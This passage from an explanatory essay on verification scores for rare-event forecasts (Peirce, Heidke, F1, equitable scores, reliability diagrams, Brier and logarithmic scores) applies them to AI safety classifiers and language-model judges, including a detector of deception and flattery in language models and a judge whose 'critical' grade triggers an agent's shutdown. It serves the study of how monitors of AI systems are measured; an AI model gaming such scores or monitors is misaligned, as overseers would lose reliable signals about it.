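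F1 therefore also depends on the base rate, as Gilbert said the threat score does. The hypothetical classifier from the first section caught 80% of dangerous responses and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. The table shows its scores as dangerous responses become rarer and those two rates stay the same.

| Base rate | F1 | Threat score | Equitable threat score | Peirce skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
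| 50% | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| 0.5% | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.74 |

The equitable threat score corrects for chance, but it still falls almost as steeply as the plain threat score when events become rarer. F1 scores from test sets with different shares of harmful cases are not comparable. Llama Guard's F1 of 0.85 on the mostly harmful prompts described earlier would drop to 0.55 if only 5% of the prompts were harmful and its hit rate and false positive rate stayed the same.

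### Ebert and Milne's case for Peirce's score

Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, argue that a measure of skill on rare, severe events should correct for chance, judge the forecasts against the events rather than the reverse, and count a miss as worse than a false alarm. They conclude that Peirce's score is the only published one that meets all three requirements.

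Accuracy doesn't correct for chance, and neither do the threat score and F1, though their failure is less obvious. A random forecaster's score on these two measures depends on the contingency table, so the same F1 can be better than chance on one test and worse on another. A classifier that blocked every prompt in the Llama Guard test would have had an F1 of 0.95, well above Llama Guard's 0.85, without distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its Peirce score would have been 0, compared with 0.69 for Llama Guard.

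The requirement about forecasts and events draws on an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine instead of the butter on his list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the detective's list. Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit". Ebert and Milne hold that a forecaster is like the detective, so a score should take the events as fixed and measure how well the forecasts matched them. Peirce's score does this. Clayton's measures how well the events matched the forecasts, and Doolittle's score and F1 mix the two. Heidke's score, in their view, has no coherent definition of a perfect performance. Its divisor is based on every forecast being right, but its correction for chance keeps the forecaster's actual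 number of warnings. Finley gave 100 warnings and there were 51 tornadoes, so he could not have been right every time with that number of warnings.

This is a good argument about skill, but people who receive a warning also need to know how likely it is to be right. Precision, the share of warnings that come true, estimates this, but direction of fit would exclude it from the score. Stephenson recalls the boy who cried wolf, whose neighbors stopped listening after too many false alarms. Ebert and Milne say they are concerned with the quality of forecasts, not their value to users, so their argument gives no reason to stop reporting precision alongside a skill score.

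To show that errors need different weights, they compare two sets of forecasts.

| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct negatives | Peirce | Heidke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 500 | 0.823 | 0.619 |
| Forecast B | 5 | 1 | 5 | 500 | 0.498 | 0.619 |

A and B are both 98.8% accurate and have the same Heidke score, although B missed five events and A missed one. The comparison is not quite fair, because A faced six events and B faced ten, so they cannot be forecasts for the same days. Suppose instead that a forecaster faced B's ten events, made nine hits and one miss, and raised five false alarms. Accuracy would again be 98.8%, but the Heidke score would be 0.744 and the threat score 0.60, compared with 0.619 and 0.45 for B. With the same events, these scores are also higher for the forecaster with fewer misses. Ebert and Milne concede that Heidke's score provides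 the right incentive when events are rare. The scores differ in how much more weight they give to catching an event than to avoiding a false alarm.

That difference affects practical choices, such as when to issue an avalanche warning. One way to forecast avalanches is to find the past days most similar to today, count how many of them had avalanches, and issue a warning if the count reaches some number *k*. Ebert and Milne reexamined a 2004 study that tried different values of *k* on Swiss and Scottish data. Peirce's score was highest with *k* at 2 in Switzerland and 3 in Scotland, while Heidke's was highest at 3 and 5. Accuracy kept rising or leveled off as *k* increased. In the Swiss data, never issuing a warning would have been the most accurate policy, because at least 70% of the warnings were wrong at every value of *k*.

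### When the event is very rare

Peirce's score also has a serious weakness. As CAWCR notes, it approaches the hit rate when events are rare, because the huge number of correct negatives makes the false positive rate tiny. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) show in *The extreme dependency score* that this requires the frequency bias to stay within bounds and the hit rate to fall more slowly than it would for random forecasts as the event becomes rarer.

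Finley's table shows how little false alarms then affect the Peirce score. If he had raised 144 instead of 72, his Peirce score would have dropped only from 0.523 to 0.497, while his threat score would have dropped from 0.228 to 0.144. A forecaster who warned on 1,000 of the 2,803 occasions and caught 50 of the 51 tornadoes would beat Finley with a Peirce score of 0.635, even though 95% of the warnings would be wrong. The threat score would be only 0.05.

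The gap arises because the two scores weigh misses against false alarms differently. Each miss lowers Peirce's score by 1/51 and each false alarm lowers it by 1/2,752, so one miss counts as much as about 54 false alarms. Under the threat score, the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss is the reciprocal of the score itself, which is about 4.4 for Finley's forecasts. He could have turned one miss into a hit, issued 4.4 more false alarms, and kept the same threat score.

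Ebert and Milne regard the preference for extra warnings as a merit, because missing a severe event usually does more harm than a false alarm. They accept that there can be too many warnings, and that the limit depends on the event and on how the public reacts. But the weight Peirce's score gives to a miss, relative to a false alarm, is the number of non-events divided by the number of events, regardless of the harm. If tornadoes had been ten times rarer and just as deadly, it would have been about 540. On the Llama Guard test, where harmful prompts outnumbered harmless ones, it falls to about 0.1, so one false alarm counts as much as nearly ten misses. Ebert and Milne acknowledge that the weighting becomes a liability when severe events are common, as harmful cases often are in test sets for safety classifiers. Peirce's score is still a reasonable measure of how well a classifier separates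 two groups.

For forecasts of ever rarer events, the hit rate itself usually shrinks, and most scores shrink with it. Stephenson and colleagues found this in 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As the rainfall threshold rose, both the Peirce score and the equitable threat score fell toward zero, which could suggest that nobody can forecast heavy rain. They proposed an alternative, the extreme dependency score, that measures how slowly the hit rate falls:

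2 ln[(*a* + *c*)/*n*]/ln(*a*/*n*) − 1, where *n* is the total number of cases

The extreme dependency score is 1 for perfect forecasts and stayed near 0.65 for the Eskdalemuir forecasts as the threshold rose. However, the formula does not count false alarms, so a forecaster who always predicts the event also scores 1. Stephenson and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the frequency bias alongside it.

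### When nobody can count the correct negatives

The threat score has an advantage when the number of correct negatives is arbitrary. Finley had 2,680 of them because he forecast for 18 districts, mostly in eight-hour periods. If he had divided quiet areas into smaller districts and had ten times as many correct negatives, with everything else unchanged, his Peirce score would have risen from 0.523 to 0.546, while his threat score would have stayed at 0.228. The same problem arises when a language model searches a long program for security flaws. The number of places where it correctly reported nothing depends on whether the evaluator counts lines, functions or files.

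Ecologists have made a similar case for leaving out correct negatives. Beh cites a 1981 argument that counting the places where two rare species are both absent would make them seem to live together, even if people seldom find them together. The statistician Ian Jolliffe defended F1, under the name "Dice coefficient", for cases where correct negatives are unknown, hard to define or so numerous that they dominate other measures.

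Ebert and Milne reply that without the number of correct negatives, it is difficult or impossible to tell whether a forecaster beat chance. They would use the threat score or F1 only when that number is unknown or ill-defined, which they consider unusual for rare, severe events. Their advice seems right for a classifier that checks a fixed set of responses, since each harmless response is one case. For the search through a program, the threat score is safer than a Peirce score based on an arbitrary number of correct negatives, but it can compare systems only on the same material.

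A single score doesn't show whether the errors were misses or false alarms. The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen concluded this from Finley's table in 1893. According to Murphy, Köppen thought it almost as impossible to express the worth of a forecast in one number as that of a person or a nation. He preferred to show what followed each kind of forecast. Finley's tornado forecasts came true 28% of the time, and his no-tornado forecasts more than 99% of the time. Those two figures leave out the hit rate, the share of tornadoes that were forecast, which was 55% and which someone in the path of a tornado would most want to know.

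## Equitable scores and how forecasters can exploit a score

By the early 1990s meteorologists had so many scores that they needed rules for choosing among them. In 1992 Lev Gandin and Allan Murphy proposed a rule called equitability, which requires that a score give all forecasters with no skill the same expected result, however they guess.

The threat score and F1 both break this rule. On F1, a classifier that blocked every prompt would have scored higher than Llama Guard. *Equitability revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) shows that any score that breaks the rule will sometimes rank guessing above skilled forecasting. A forecaster might even score higher by abandoning their methods and guessing.

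### Gandin and Murphy's two requirements

The first requirement is that all random forecasts, including constant ones such as "always yes", have the same expected score, usually zero. The second is that the score is a weighted sum of the four cells of the contingency table, divided by the number of cases. The weights may depend on the base rate but on nothing else in the table.

These requirements almost determine the weights. Let *s* be the base rate. A forecaster who always says "yes" gets a hit on a share *s* of occasions and a false alarm on the rest. So *s* times the weight of a hit plus (1 − *s*) times the weight of a false alarm must equal zero. For a forecaster who always says "no", the same must hold for misses and correct negatives. If both kinds of error get a weight of −1, the other two weights follow.

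| | Event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast** | (1 − *s*)/*s* | −1 |
| **Not forecast** | −1 | *s*/(1 − *s*) |

Someone who says "yes" at random is mixing the two constant forecasts, so their expected score is also zero. A perfect forecaster gets (1 − *s*) from the events and *s* from the non-events, for a total of 1.

In Finley's table the base rate is 1.8%, so a hit earns about 54 points and a correct negative about 0.02. His 28 hits earn 1,510.9 points, his 2,680 correct negatives earn 49.7, and his 95 errors cost 95. The total is 1,465.6, or 0.523 per forecast, which is exactly his Peirce score. The two always agree. With *n* cases, *a* + *c* equals *ns* and *b* + *d* equals *n*(1 − *s*), and substituting these into the weighted sum leaves

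*a*/(*ns*) − *b*/[*n*(1 − *s*)] = hit rate − false positive rate

A miss lowers the score far more than a false alarm does, even though both have a weight of −1. A forecaster who misses a tornado loses that point and also forgoes the 54 points for a hit, so the miss lowers the score by about 55 points, compared with about 1.02 for a false alarm. This is the same 54 to 1 ratio found earlier for Peirce's score. Other weights give the same total, for example 1/*s* for a hit, −1/(1 − *s*) for a false alarm and nothing for the other two cells. Hogan and colleagues conclude that only Peirce's score meets both requirements, apart from versions that rescale it or add a constant.

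They would drop the second requirement. The Heidke score meets the first one, but its weights change with the number of warnings, so it fails the second. They think Gandin and Murphy may have included the second requirement simply to make the mathematics manageable. In *A new equitable score suitable for verifying precipitation in numerical weather prediction* (2010), Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues prefer to keep it, because fixed weights help an evaluator find out why one system beat another on a particular day. The Heidke score lacks that practical advantage but is just as fair to people who guess.

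### Gerrity's scores for ordered categories

Many forecasts and grades have more than two levels. In 1992 Joseph Gerrity extended Peirce's score to ordered categories. His method cuts the scale at each boundary in turn (two cuts for three categories), scores each cut as a yes-or-no forecast and averages the results.

Suppose a language-model judge grades failures as minor, moderate or critical, and 90% are truly minor, 9% moderate and 1% critical. The first cut separates minor failures from the rest, and the second separates out critical failures. A judge that recognizes a critical failure earns 9 points on the first cut and 99 on the second, for an average of 54.

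| Judge's grade | Truly minor | Truly moderate | Truly critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minor** | 0.06 | −0.49 | −1 |
| **Moderate** | −0.49 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| **Critical** | −1 | 4.0 | 54 |

A judge who grades a critical failure as moderate still gets 4 points, because the first cut was right. This partial credit makes sense for wind forecasts, where being off by one category is better than being off by three. It makes less sense if an operator shuts an agent down only when the grade is "critical", since the agent would keep running. The score does penalize the error heavily, by 50 points compared with the correct grade, but anyone who sees only the total can't tell whether the error happened.

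A few rare cases can dominate a Gerrity score. One example in Kluepfel (2004), *Equitable Skill Score Use in the U.S. National Weather Service*, has 61 forecasts and a top category that occurred once. Getting that case right earned 30.5 of the 61 available points. The Service's wind forecasts scored 0.38 in 2001 and 0.53 in 2004, with about 28,000 forecasts each year. Forecasters correctly predicted one of nine winds above 32 knots in 2001 and eight of ten in 2004. Someone worried about decisive outcomes would want those cases to matter, but with only nine or ten a year, much of the improvement could be luck.

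Luck can affect even a perfect judge's score if the weights come from long-run base rates. On a test of 100 failures with 90 minor, 10 moderate and no critical cases, a perfect judge would score 0.51 with the weights above. With 90 minor, 8 moderate and 2 critical cases, the same judge would score 1.49. Rodwell and colleagues designed a rainfall score, SEEPS, that avoids this by giving every correct forecast an error of zero. It differs from Gerrity's score by an amount that depends only on what happened. They found it less sensitive to sampling luck than Gerrity's score for systems with an expected skill above one half.

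### Why the equitable threat score is not equitable

Despite its name, the equitable threat score fails both of Gandin and Murphy's requirements. It fails the second because hits appear in its denominator as well as its numerator, so no fixed set of weights can reproduce it. A small example from Hogan and colleagues shows that it also fails the first. A forecaster makes four forecasts, two of them "yes", and the event occurs twice. If the forecaster is guessing, three results are possible.

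| Hits | Probability | Equitable threat score | Heidke score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/6 | −1/3 | −1 |

Random guessing has an expected Heidke score of zero but an expected equitable threat score of 1/9, because a lucky guess raises the equitable threat score more than an unlucky one lowers it. Constant forecasts still score zero, which may explain why the score was called equitable. According to Hogan and colleagues, the researchers who first used the name in print, in 1992, had checked constant forecasts but overlooked other random forecasts.

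A guesser's expected score is positive unless their forecasts are constant, but it falls below 0.01 once there are more than about 30 forecasts. For a guesser who issued warnings as often as Finley did over 2,803 forecasts, it is 0.0001. The error therefore matters for a test with a dozen cases but hardly at all for one with thousands. Hogan and colleagues call such scores "asymptotically equitable", meaning that they become equitable as the sample grows. They recommend replacing the name "equitable threat score" with "Gilbert skill score". The Developmental Testbed Center's *Binary Categorical Skill Scores* uses the new name, while JWGFVR still lists the old one first.

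A fair score alone also doesn't show that a forecaster has beaten chance. To check this, an evaluator can calculate how often someone issuing the same number of warnings at random would do at least as well. For Finley's forecasts, Hogan and colleagues put that probability at 6 in 10²⁹, whichever of their scores one uses.

### Scores for ever rarer events

Most scores, equitable or not, shrink toward zero as the event becomes more extreme, as they did for the Eskdalemuir rain forecasts. Ferro and Stephenson explain why in *Extremal Dependence Indices* (2011). Suppose a forecaster issues as many warnings as there are events. If the warnings are random, the share of all forecasts that are hits is the square of the base rate, so making the event ten times rarer leaves a hundredth as many hits. A perfect forecaster would still have a tenth as many hits as before, and real forecasters fall in between.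 At Eskdalemuir, hits fell about 16-fold for each tenfold drop in the base rate, so the hit rate fell by a factor of about 1.6, and Peirce's score fell with it.

In the earlier example, dangerous responses became rarer but no harder to recognize, so only scores that depend on the base rate fell. At Eskdalemuir, raising the rainfall threshold changed the forecasting problem, and when that happens even a score that doesn't depend on the base rate can shrink to zero.

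The extreme dependency score avoids this by measuring how fast the hits disappear. But Ferro and Stephenson show that because the score ignores false alarms, a forecaster does best by warning whenever there is any chance of the event. The score also depends on the base rate. In their example, a forecaster with a hit rate of 55% and a false positive rate of 5% scores 0.59 when the base rate is 10% and 0.34 when it is 30%, although the forecaster is equally good at separating events from non-events.

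In 2009 Hogan and two other researchers proposed a symmetric version, which takes the number of warnings into account. If *q* is the share of occasions with a warning, it is

ln(*sq*)/ln(*a*/*n*) − 1

A forecaster who always warns now scores 0 instead of 1. The score still depends on the base rate, but in the same example it falls only from 0.59 to 0.56.

Ferro and Stephenson removed that dependence by building two new indices from the hit rate *H* and the false positive rate *F* alone. The extremal dependence index is

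(ln *F* − ln *H*)/(ln *F* + ln *H*)

The symmetric extremal dependence index subtracts ln(1 − *F*) from the top of this fraction and adds ln(1 − *H*), and adds both terms to the bottom. Its value stays the same if "event" and "no event" are swapped. In the example, the two indices are 0.67 and 0.71 at both base rates.

Each repair leaves some room for a forecaster to exploit the score. The first index reaches 1 when there are no misses, even if there are many false alarms. The symmetric index is undefined when any cell of the table is empty, which is a problem for a small safety test in which a classifier misses nothing. The table below applies all four scores to Finley's forecasts and to two alternative sets. In one, he changes a random tenth of his "no tornado" forecasts to warnings. The other set comes from the forecaster described earlier, who warned on 1,000 occasions and caught 50 of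 the 51 tornadoes.

| Score | Finley | Random extra warnings | 1,000 warnings, 50 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme dependency score | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Symmetric version | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Extremal dependence index | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Symmetric index | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

Random extra warnings raise only the original score. But both 2011 indices strongly favor the forecaster with 1,000 warnings, 95% of which were wrong, while the 2009 score does not. Ferro and Stephenson advise adjusting the forecasts before calculating any of these scores, so that warnings are as common as events. This would remove the advantage of warning too often, but for a safety classifier it would mean measuring performance at a threshold the operator may never use.

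These scores also need large samples. According to Hogan and colleagues, with a base rate of 2% and 1,000 forecasts, a guesser who warns as often as the event occurs can expect about −0.5 on the symmetric version of the extreme dependency score. The expected score comes within 0.01 of zero only beyond 25,000 forecasts. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the score only if a guesser could expect at least ten hits. In Finley's table, a guesser could expect only 1.82.

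They also offer a correction that subtracts a guesser's expected score and divides the result by the gap between that expected score and a perfect score. This makes the score equitable at any sample size and raises Finley's from 0.59 to 0.65, but calculating the guesser's expected score usually requires a computer.

### What counts as hedging

Hedging is easy to define for a probability forecast, because the forecaster could have stated their actual belief. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance of a tornado but must answer yes or no cannot state that belief. As Jolliffe points out in *Playing the score*, either answer differs from it, so every yes-or-no forecast is hedged in a sense.

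One way around this is to give forecasters a rule, such as "warn if the probability is above 50%", and choose a score whose expected value is best when they follow the rule. Meteorologists call such a score consistent with the rule. If the score and the rule don't match, forecasters can expect a better score by breaking the rule.

Another test of a score is whether a forecaster can expect to raise it by changing some answers at random. Accuracy fails this test whenever false alarms outnumber hits or misses outnumber correct negatives. Finley had 72 false alarms and 28 hits, so changing some of his warnings to "no tornado" at random would have raised his expected accuracy. Peirce's score passes because random changes lower the expected score of anyone who does better than chance.

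Jolliffe conjectured that equitability makes hedging impossible for forecasts in categories, but asked whether forecasters can depart from their beliefs only by making random changes. A forecaster who can rank occasions by risk can instead add warnings on the riskiest ones, and the 1,000-warning forecaster beat Finley on Peirce's score too. Equitability keeps guessers from gaining by guessing differently, but it gives much less protection against a skilled forecaster who studies the score. A developer who tunes a classifier's threshold to get the best benchmark result is doing much the same thing, perhaps without thinking of it as hedging.

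### False skill from pooling

Even an equitable score can credit forecasters with skill they don't have if evaluators combine cases with different base rates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two islands where nobody can forecast the weather, so forecasters can only guess from each island's long-term frequencies.

Suppose the event occurs on 90% of days on one island and 10% on the other, and the forecaster randomly says "yes" at each island's rate. Over 100 days on each island, the expected results are as follows.

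| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct negatives | Peirce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet island | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Dry island | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 0 |
| Both together | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 | 0.64 |

The forecaster has no skill on either island, but the combined table gives a Peirce score of 0.64 and an equitable threat score of 0.47, both entirely because the forecaster knows which island is wetter.

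Pooling can also give one group of cases too much weight. In another of their simulations, forecasts on an island where the event was rare had an equitable threat score of about zero. On the other island, where the event occurred on 26% of days, the score was 0.53. The pooled score was 0.50, close to the second island's score, because that island supplied more than 98% of the hits.

The effect is large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras examined 25 winters of forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the continental United States. The equitable threat score averaged 0.28 across locations, but was 0.42 when they pooled all the cases in one table. Forecasts scored best in places where such rain was common, including the Southeast and the West Coast. Inflated scores also make it harder to compare models, since the same differences in climate raise the scores of both good and mediocre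 models.

One could defend the pooled score as a correct measure of skill against a different baseline, the average climate of all the locations. Hamill and Juras accept that one can calculate it this way but argue that one shouldn't, because people will mistake differences between places for forecasting skill, even though residents already know whether they live on the wet island.

Benchmarks for AI systems can have the same flaw. Suppose a safety test contains 100 prompts about weapons, 90 of them harmful, and 100 about cooking, 10 of them harmful. A classifier that blocks every prompt about weapons and none about cooking would have an F1 of 0.90 and a Peirce score of 0.80 overall, but a Peirce score of zero within each topic. The overall scores would be informative if real users sent the same mix of prompts, because blocking by topic would then stop 90% of the harmful ones. But the classifier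 would block every legitimate question about weapons, and its overall scores would be a poor guide to its performance on a service where most questions about weapons are harmless.

Hamill and Juras suggest scoring each group separately and then averaging, with weights based on the number of cases. Alternatively, evaluators can define the event so that it is equally common everywhere, such as rain in the top tenth of what each place usually gets. A benchmark designer could similarly pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic, so that a classifier would gain nothing by recognizing the topic. Separate scores are less precise when groups are small, and a few odd groups can distort their average. Hamill and Juras also advise checking that a forecast with no skill scores zero. For the safety test, the no-skill forecast could come from a classifier that sees only the topic label.

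### Equitability and propriety

Equitability concerns the scores that forecasters with no skill can expect, while propriety concerns whether forecasters can expect to improve their scores by misstating their beliefs. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that no score for probability forecasts can have both properties if it is an average of separate scores for each forecast.

The conflict is easiest to see for a forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days. Under a strictly proper score, a constant forecast of 30% must have a better expected score than any other constant forecast. Under an equitable score, all constant forecasts must have the same expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, and lower values are better. Its expected value is 0.21 for a constant forecast of 30%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 0%.

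One can design an equitable score for probabilities, but it would give forecasters good reason to misreport their beliefs. Jolliffe gives a formula that divides the absolute error by the base rate when the event occurs and by one minus the base rate when it does not, then subtracts 1. Lower scores are better, and every constant forecast has an expected score of zero. But if the base rate is 2%, a forecaster who believes the chance is 3% gets the best expected score by stating 100%.

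For probability forecasts, Jolliffe and Stephenson consider propriety more important than equitability, which they think is largely irrelevant there but highly relevant to yes-or-no forecasts. Without equitability, skill has no single zero point, so a forecaster can do worse than someone who always states the base rate and still beat someone who states random probabilities. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest crediting forecasters with skill only if they beat the best unskilled forecast.

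## Reliability diagrams and errors at the probabilities that matter

A proper score gives forecasters a reason to state the probabilities they believe, but a good average score can still hide large errors in the range of probabilities where people act on the forecast. Meteorologists look for these errors with a reliability diagram, which compares each stated probability with how often the event happened when that probability was given.

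### How to build the diagram

Suppose a safety classifier states the probability that each of 1,000 responses is dangerous, and only ever states one of three values.

| Stated probability | Responses | Dangerous | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| 80% | 50 | 20 | 40% |

An evaluator plots one point per row, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. The first two points do, but the third is far below it, because only 40% of the responses rated at 80% were dangerous. A point above the diagonal would mean that the stated probability was too low.

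A histogram under the diagram shows how many forecasts each point represents. The third point represents only 50 responses, or one in 20, but those are the ones that an operator with a 50% threshold would block, and 30 of them are harmless.

Most classifiers output many different probabilities, so evaluators usually sort the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. They then plot the average predicted probability in each bin against the observed frequency of the outcome.

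### Murphy's three terms

In 1973 Allan Murphy split the Brier score into reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Let *w* be the share of forecasts in a group, *p* the probability stated for that group, *f* the observed frequency and *s* the base rate, which is 6.6% here.

| Term | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | sum of *w*(*p* − *f*)² | 0.00800 |
| Resolution | sum of *w*(*f* − *s*)² | 0.00996 |
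| Uncertainty | *s*(1 − *s*) | 0.06164 |
| Brier score | reliability − resolution + uncertainty | 0.05968 |

The reliability term is a penalty, so its best value is zero. The whole penalty comes from the 50 responses rated at 80%. Resolution is higher when the groups' observed frequencies differ more from the base rate, so it measures discrimination. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is.

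Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* obtains the same terms by comparing three sets of forecasts. Changing the classifier's 80% forecasts to the observed 40% lowers its Brier score from 0.05968 to 0.05168, and the difference is the reliability term. A constant forecast of 6.6% scores 0.06164, which is the uncertainty. The resolution is the uncertainty minus the recalibrated score of 0.05168.

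The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated. Its diagram has a single point on the diagonal, and its reliability term is zero. But its resolution is also zero, so an operator who relied on it could only block everything or nothing.

Poor calibration can also make informative forecasts score worse than always stating the base rate. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) compares forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, on 92 days in 2016. The European weather center's ensemble, a set of 52 forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always stating the base rate. On days when between 21 and 42 of the 52 forecasts predicted rain (40% to 81%), it rained only 48% of the time. Yet the ensemble separated wet days from dry ones better than a statistically corrected version that had a better Brier score, 0.232. Recalibration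 can correct misstated probabilities, but it can't make a forecast better at separating wet days from dry ones.

### When a low calibration error is misleading

Machine learning researchers often summarize the diagram in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group:

ECE = sum of *w*|*p* − *f*|

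In the example, the gaps are 0, 0 and 40 percentage points, and the 40-point gap applies to 5% of responses, so the ECE is 0.02. A classifier that overstated every probability by two points would have the same ECE, although few operators would make different decisions because of a two-point error. Murphy's reliability term distinguishes the two cases because it squares the gaps, giving 0.008 for the example and 0.0004 for the uniform two-point error. But that term would also be tiny if the badly rated group were small enough.

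Pooling different kinds of cases can hide still more error, because overestimates on some can offset underestimates on others. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that answers questions about a text with probabilities. They asked it to detect ten kinds of failure in language models, such as flattery and deception, across 44 benchmarks. The median ECE within individual benchmarks was 0.168, because Jev's average probability differed from each benchmark's base rate. So although Jev usually ranked cases well, a threshold that works on one benchmark may fail on another.

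Even a perfectly calibrated detector would have had a median ECE of about 0.074 on these benchmarks. Chance pushes observed frequencies above or below the stated probabilities, and because ECE averages the absolute gaps, they cannot cancel out. An ECE from a small test therefore needs to be compared with the value that chance alone would produce.

*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proves that ECE is not a valid guide for every decision threshold. Some researchers instead measure calibration error by its consequences. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a measure of the most payoff people can lose by trusting miscalibrated probabilities, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) introduces a measure tied to decisions that evaluators can estimate from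 a small sample. Someone with one known threshold can start more simply by checking the observed frequency among cases just above and just below it.

### Noise in small groups

High predicted probabilities are often rare, so the points that matter most may represent only a handful of cases. If the classifier had rated five responses at 80% and two were dangerous, the point would again be at 40%. But that result could be due to chance, because if the true probability were 80%, the middle 90% of possible results would run from two dangerous responses to five. For 50 responses, that range is 35 to 44, far above a count of 20.

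Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, proposed adding consistency bars to the diagram. The bars show how far observed frequencies are likely to stray from the diagonal by chance if the stated probabilities are right, based on repeated simulations of outcomes from those probabilities. A point outside its bar is evidence of miscalibration.

A point inside the bar is much weaker evidence of calibration than a point outside it is of miscalibration. If the true rate were 40% when this classifier reports 80%, a point based on five responses would still fall inside the bar about two times in three. The usual bars are also calculated as if the cases were independent, so they are too narrow for tests built from many variations on a few templates.

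A reliability diagram can also depend heavily on the choice of bins. For one set of the Niamey forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues got drastically different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins. They recommend isotonic regression, which determines the bins from the data, assuming that a higher stated probability never means a lower true frequency.

The method sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and merges neighbors when the lower forecast has the higher event frequency. Suppose a forecaster states 10%, 20%, 40%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the event follows the second, fifth and sixth forecasts. The starting frequencies are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The second is higher than the third, so the method merges those two forecasts into a group with a frequency of one half. That is still higher than the fourth frequency, so the method adds the fourth forecast to the group, and the group's frequency drops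 to one third. The final frequencies are 0 for the first forecast, one third for the next three and 1 for the last two.

No other recalibration that keeps the forecasts in order would score better on the same data, under any proper score. Calculated this way, the three terms of the Brier score also add up exactly to the score. Siegert explains that they may not with ordinary bins, because the terms then describe the average forecast in each bin rather than the forecasts people received.

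Isotonic regression doesn't add data, however, and the top frequency of 100% in the example comes from only two cases. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add consistency bands around the diagonal or confidence bands around the estimated curve. In their simulations, isotonic regression estimated true frequencies more accurately than binning, except when the true curve was nearly flat.

### Small probabilities with large consequences

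A reliability diagram with ten equal bins puts forecasts of 0.1% and 1% in the same bin, although the difference may decide whether someone acts. Suppose the true chance of an accident is 1% and an operator takes precautions above 0.5%, a threshold that depends on what precautions and accidents cost. A forecast of 0.1% would lead the operator to skip precautions that the true chance warrants.

This error barely changes the Brier score. Stating *p* when the true chance is *q* adds (*p* − *q*)² to the expected score, which here is 0.009², or 0.000081. Stating the true chance would have an expected score of 0.0099, so the error makes the score less than 1% worse.

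The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better. It is also strictly proper. Its expected penalty is

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]

For the same error, this comes to 0.0230 − 0.0090, or about 0.014. A forecast of the true chance has an expected score of 0.056, so the error makes the expected score 25% worse.

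| Stated when the truth is 1% | Operator's choice | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | wrong | 0.000100 | infinite |
| 0.1% | wrong | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 2.1% | right | 0.000121 | 0.0036 |
| 10% | right | 0.0081 | 0.071 |

A forecast that the accident is impossible gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 2.1%. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) shows that when an event's true chance is below one half, a forecast of zero scores better than any forecast more than twice that chance. The paper's example uses a true chance of 0.1%, comparable to the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck.

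The Brier score is strictly proper, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 1% gets the best expected score by reporting 1%. *The problem with the Brier score* therefore goes too far when it concludes from similar examples that nobody should use the score to evaluate forecasts because it encourages very small or zero probabilities. The problem arises when an evaluator has to choose between two forecasts that are both wrong.

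The logarithmic score doesn't always favor the better decision either. In the table, a forecast of 10% leads to the right choice but receives five times the penalty of a 0.1% forecast. This happens because each score is in effect an average over operators with different thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and those between 0.1% and 1% make up only 0.9% of the range. The logarithmic score weights a threshold *t* by 1/[*t*(1 − *t*)], so a threshold of 0.5% counts about 50 times as much as one of 50%. But the weight grows without limit near 0 and 1. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* calls such built-in weights "pathological" because they reward performance at thresholds where one kind of error does almost no harm.

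With enough cases, counting how often the event occurs can show whether small stated probabilities are accurate. Among 1,000 cases with a stated chance of 0.1%, about one event should occur. Ten events would show that the probabilities were far too low, whatever the average score.

### Misleading metrics for language-model forecasters

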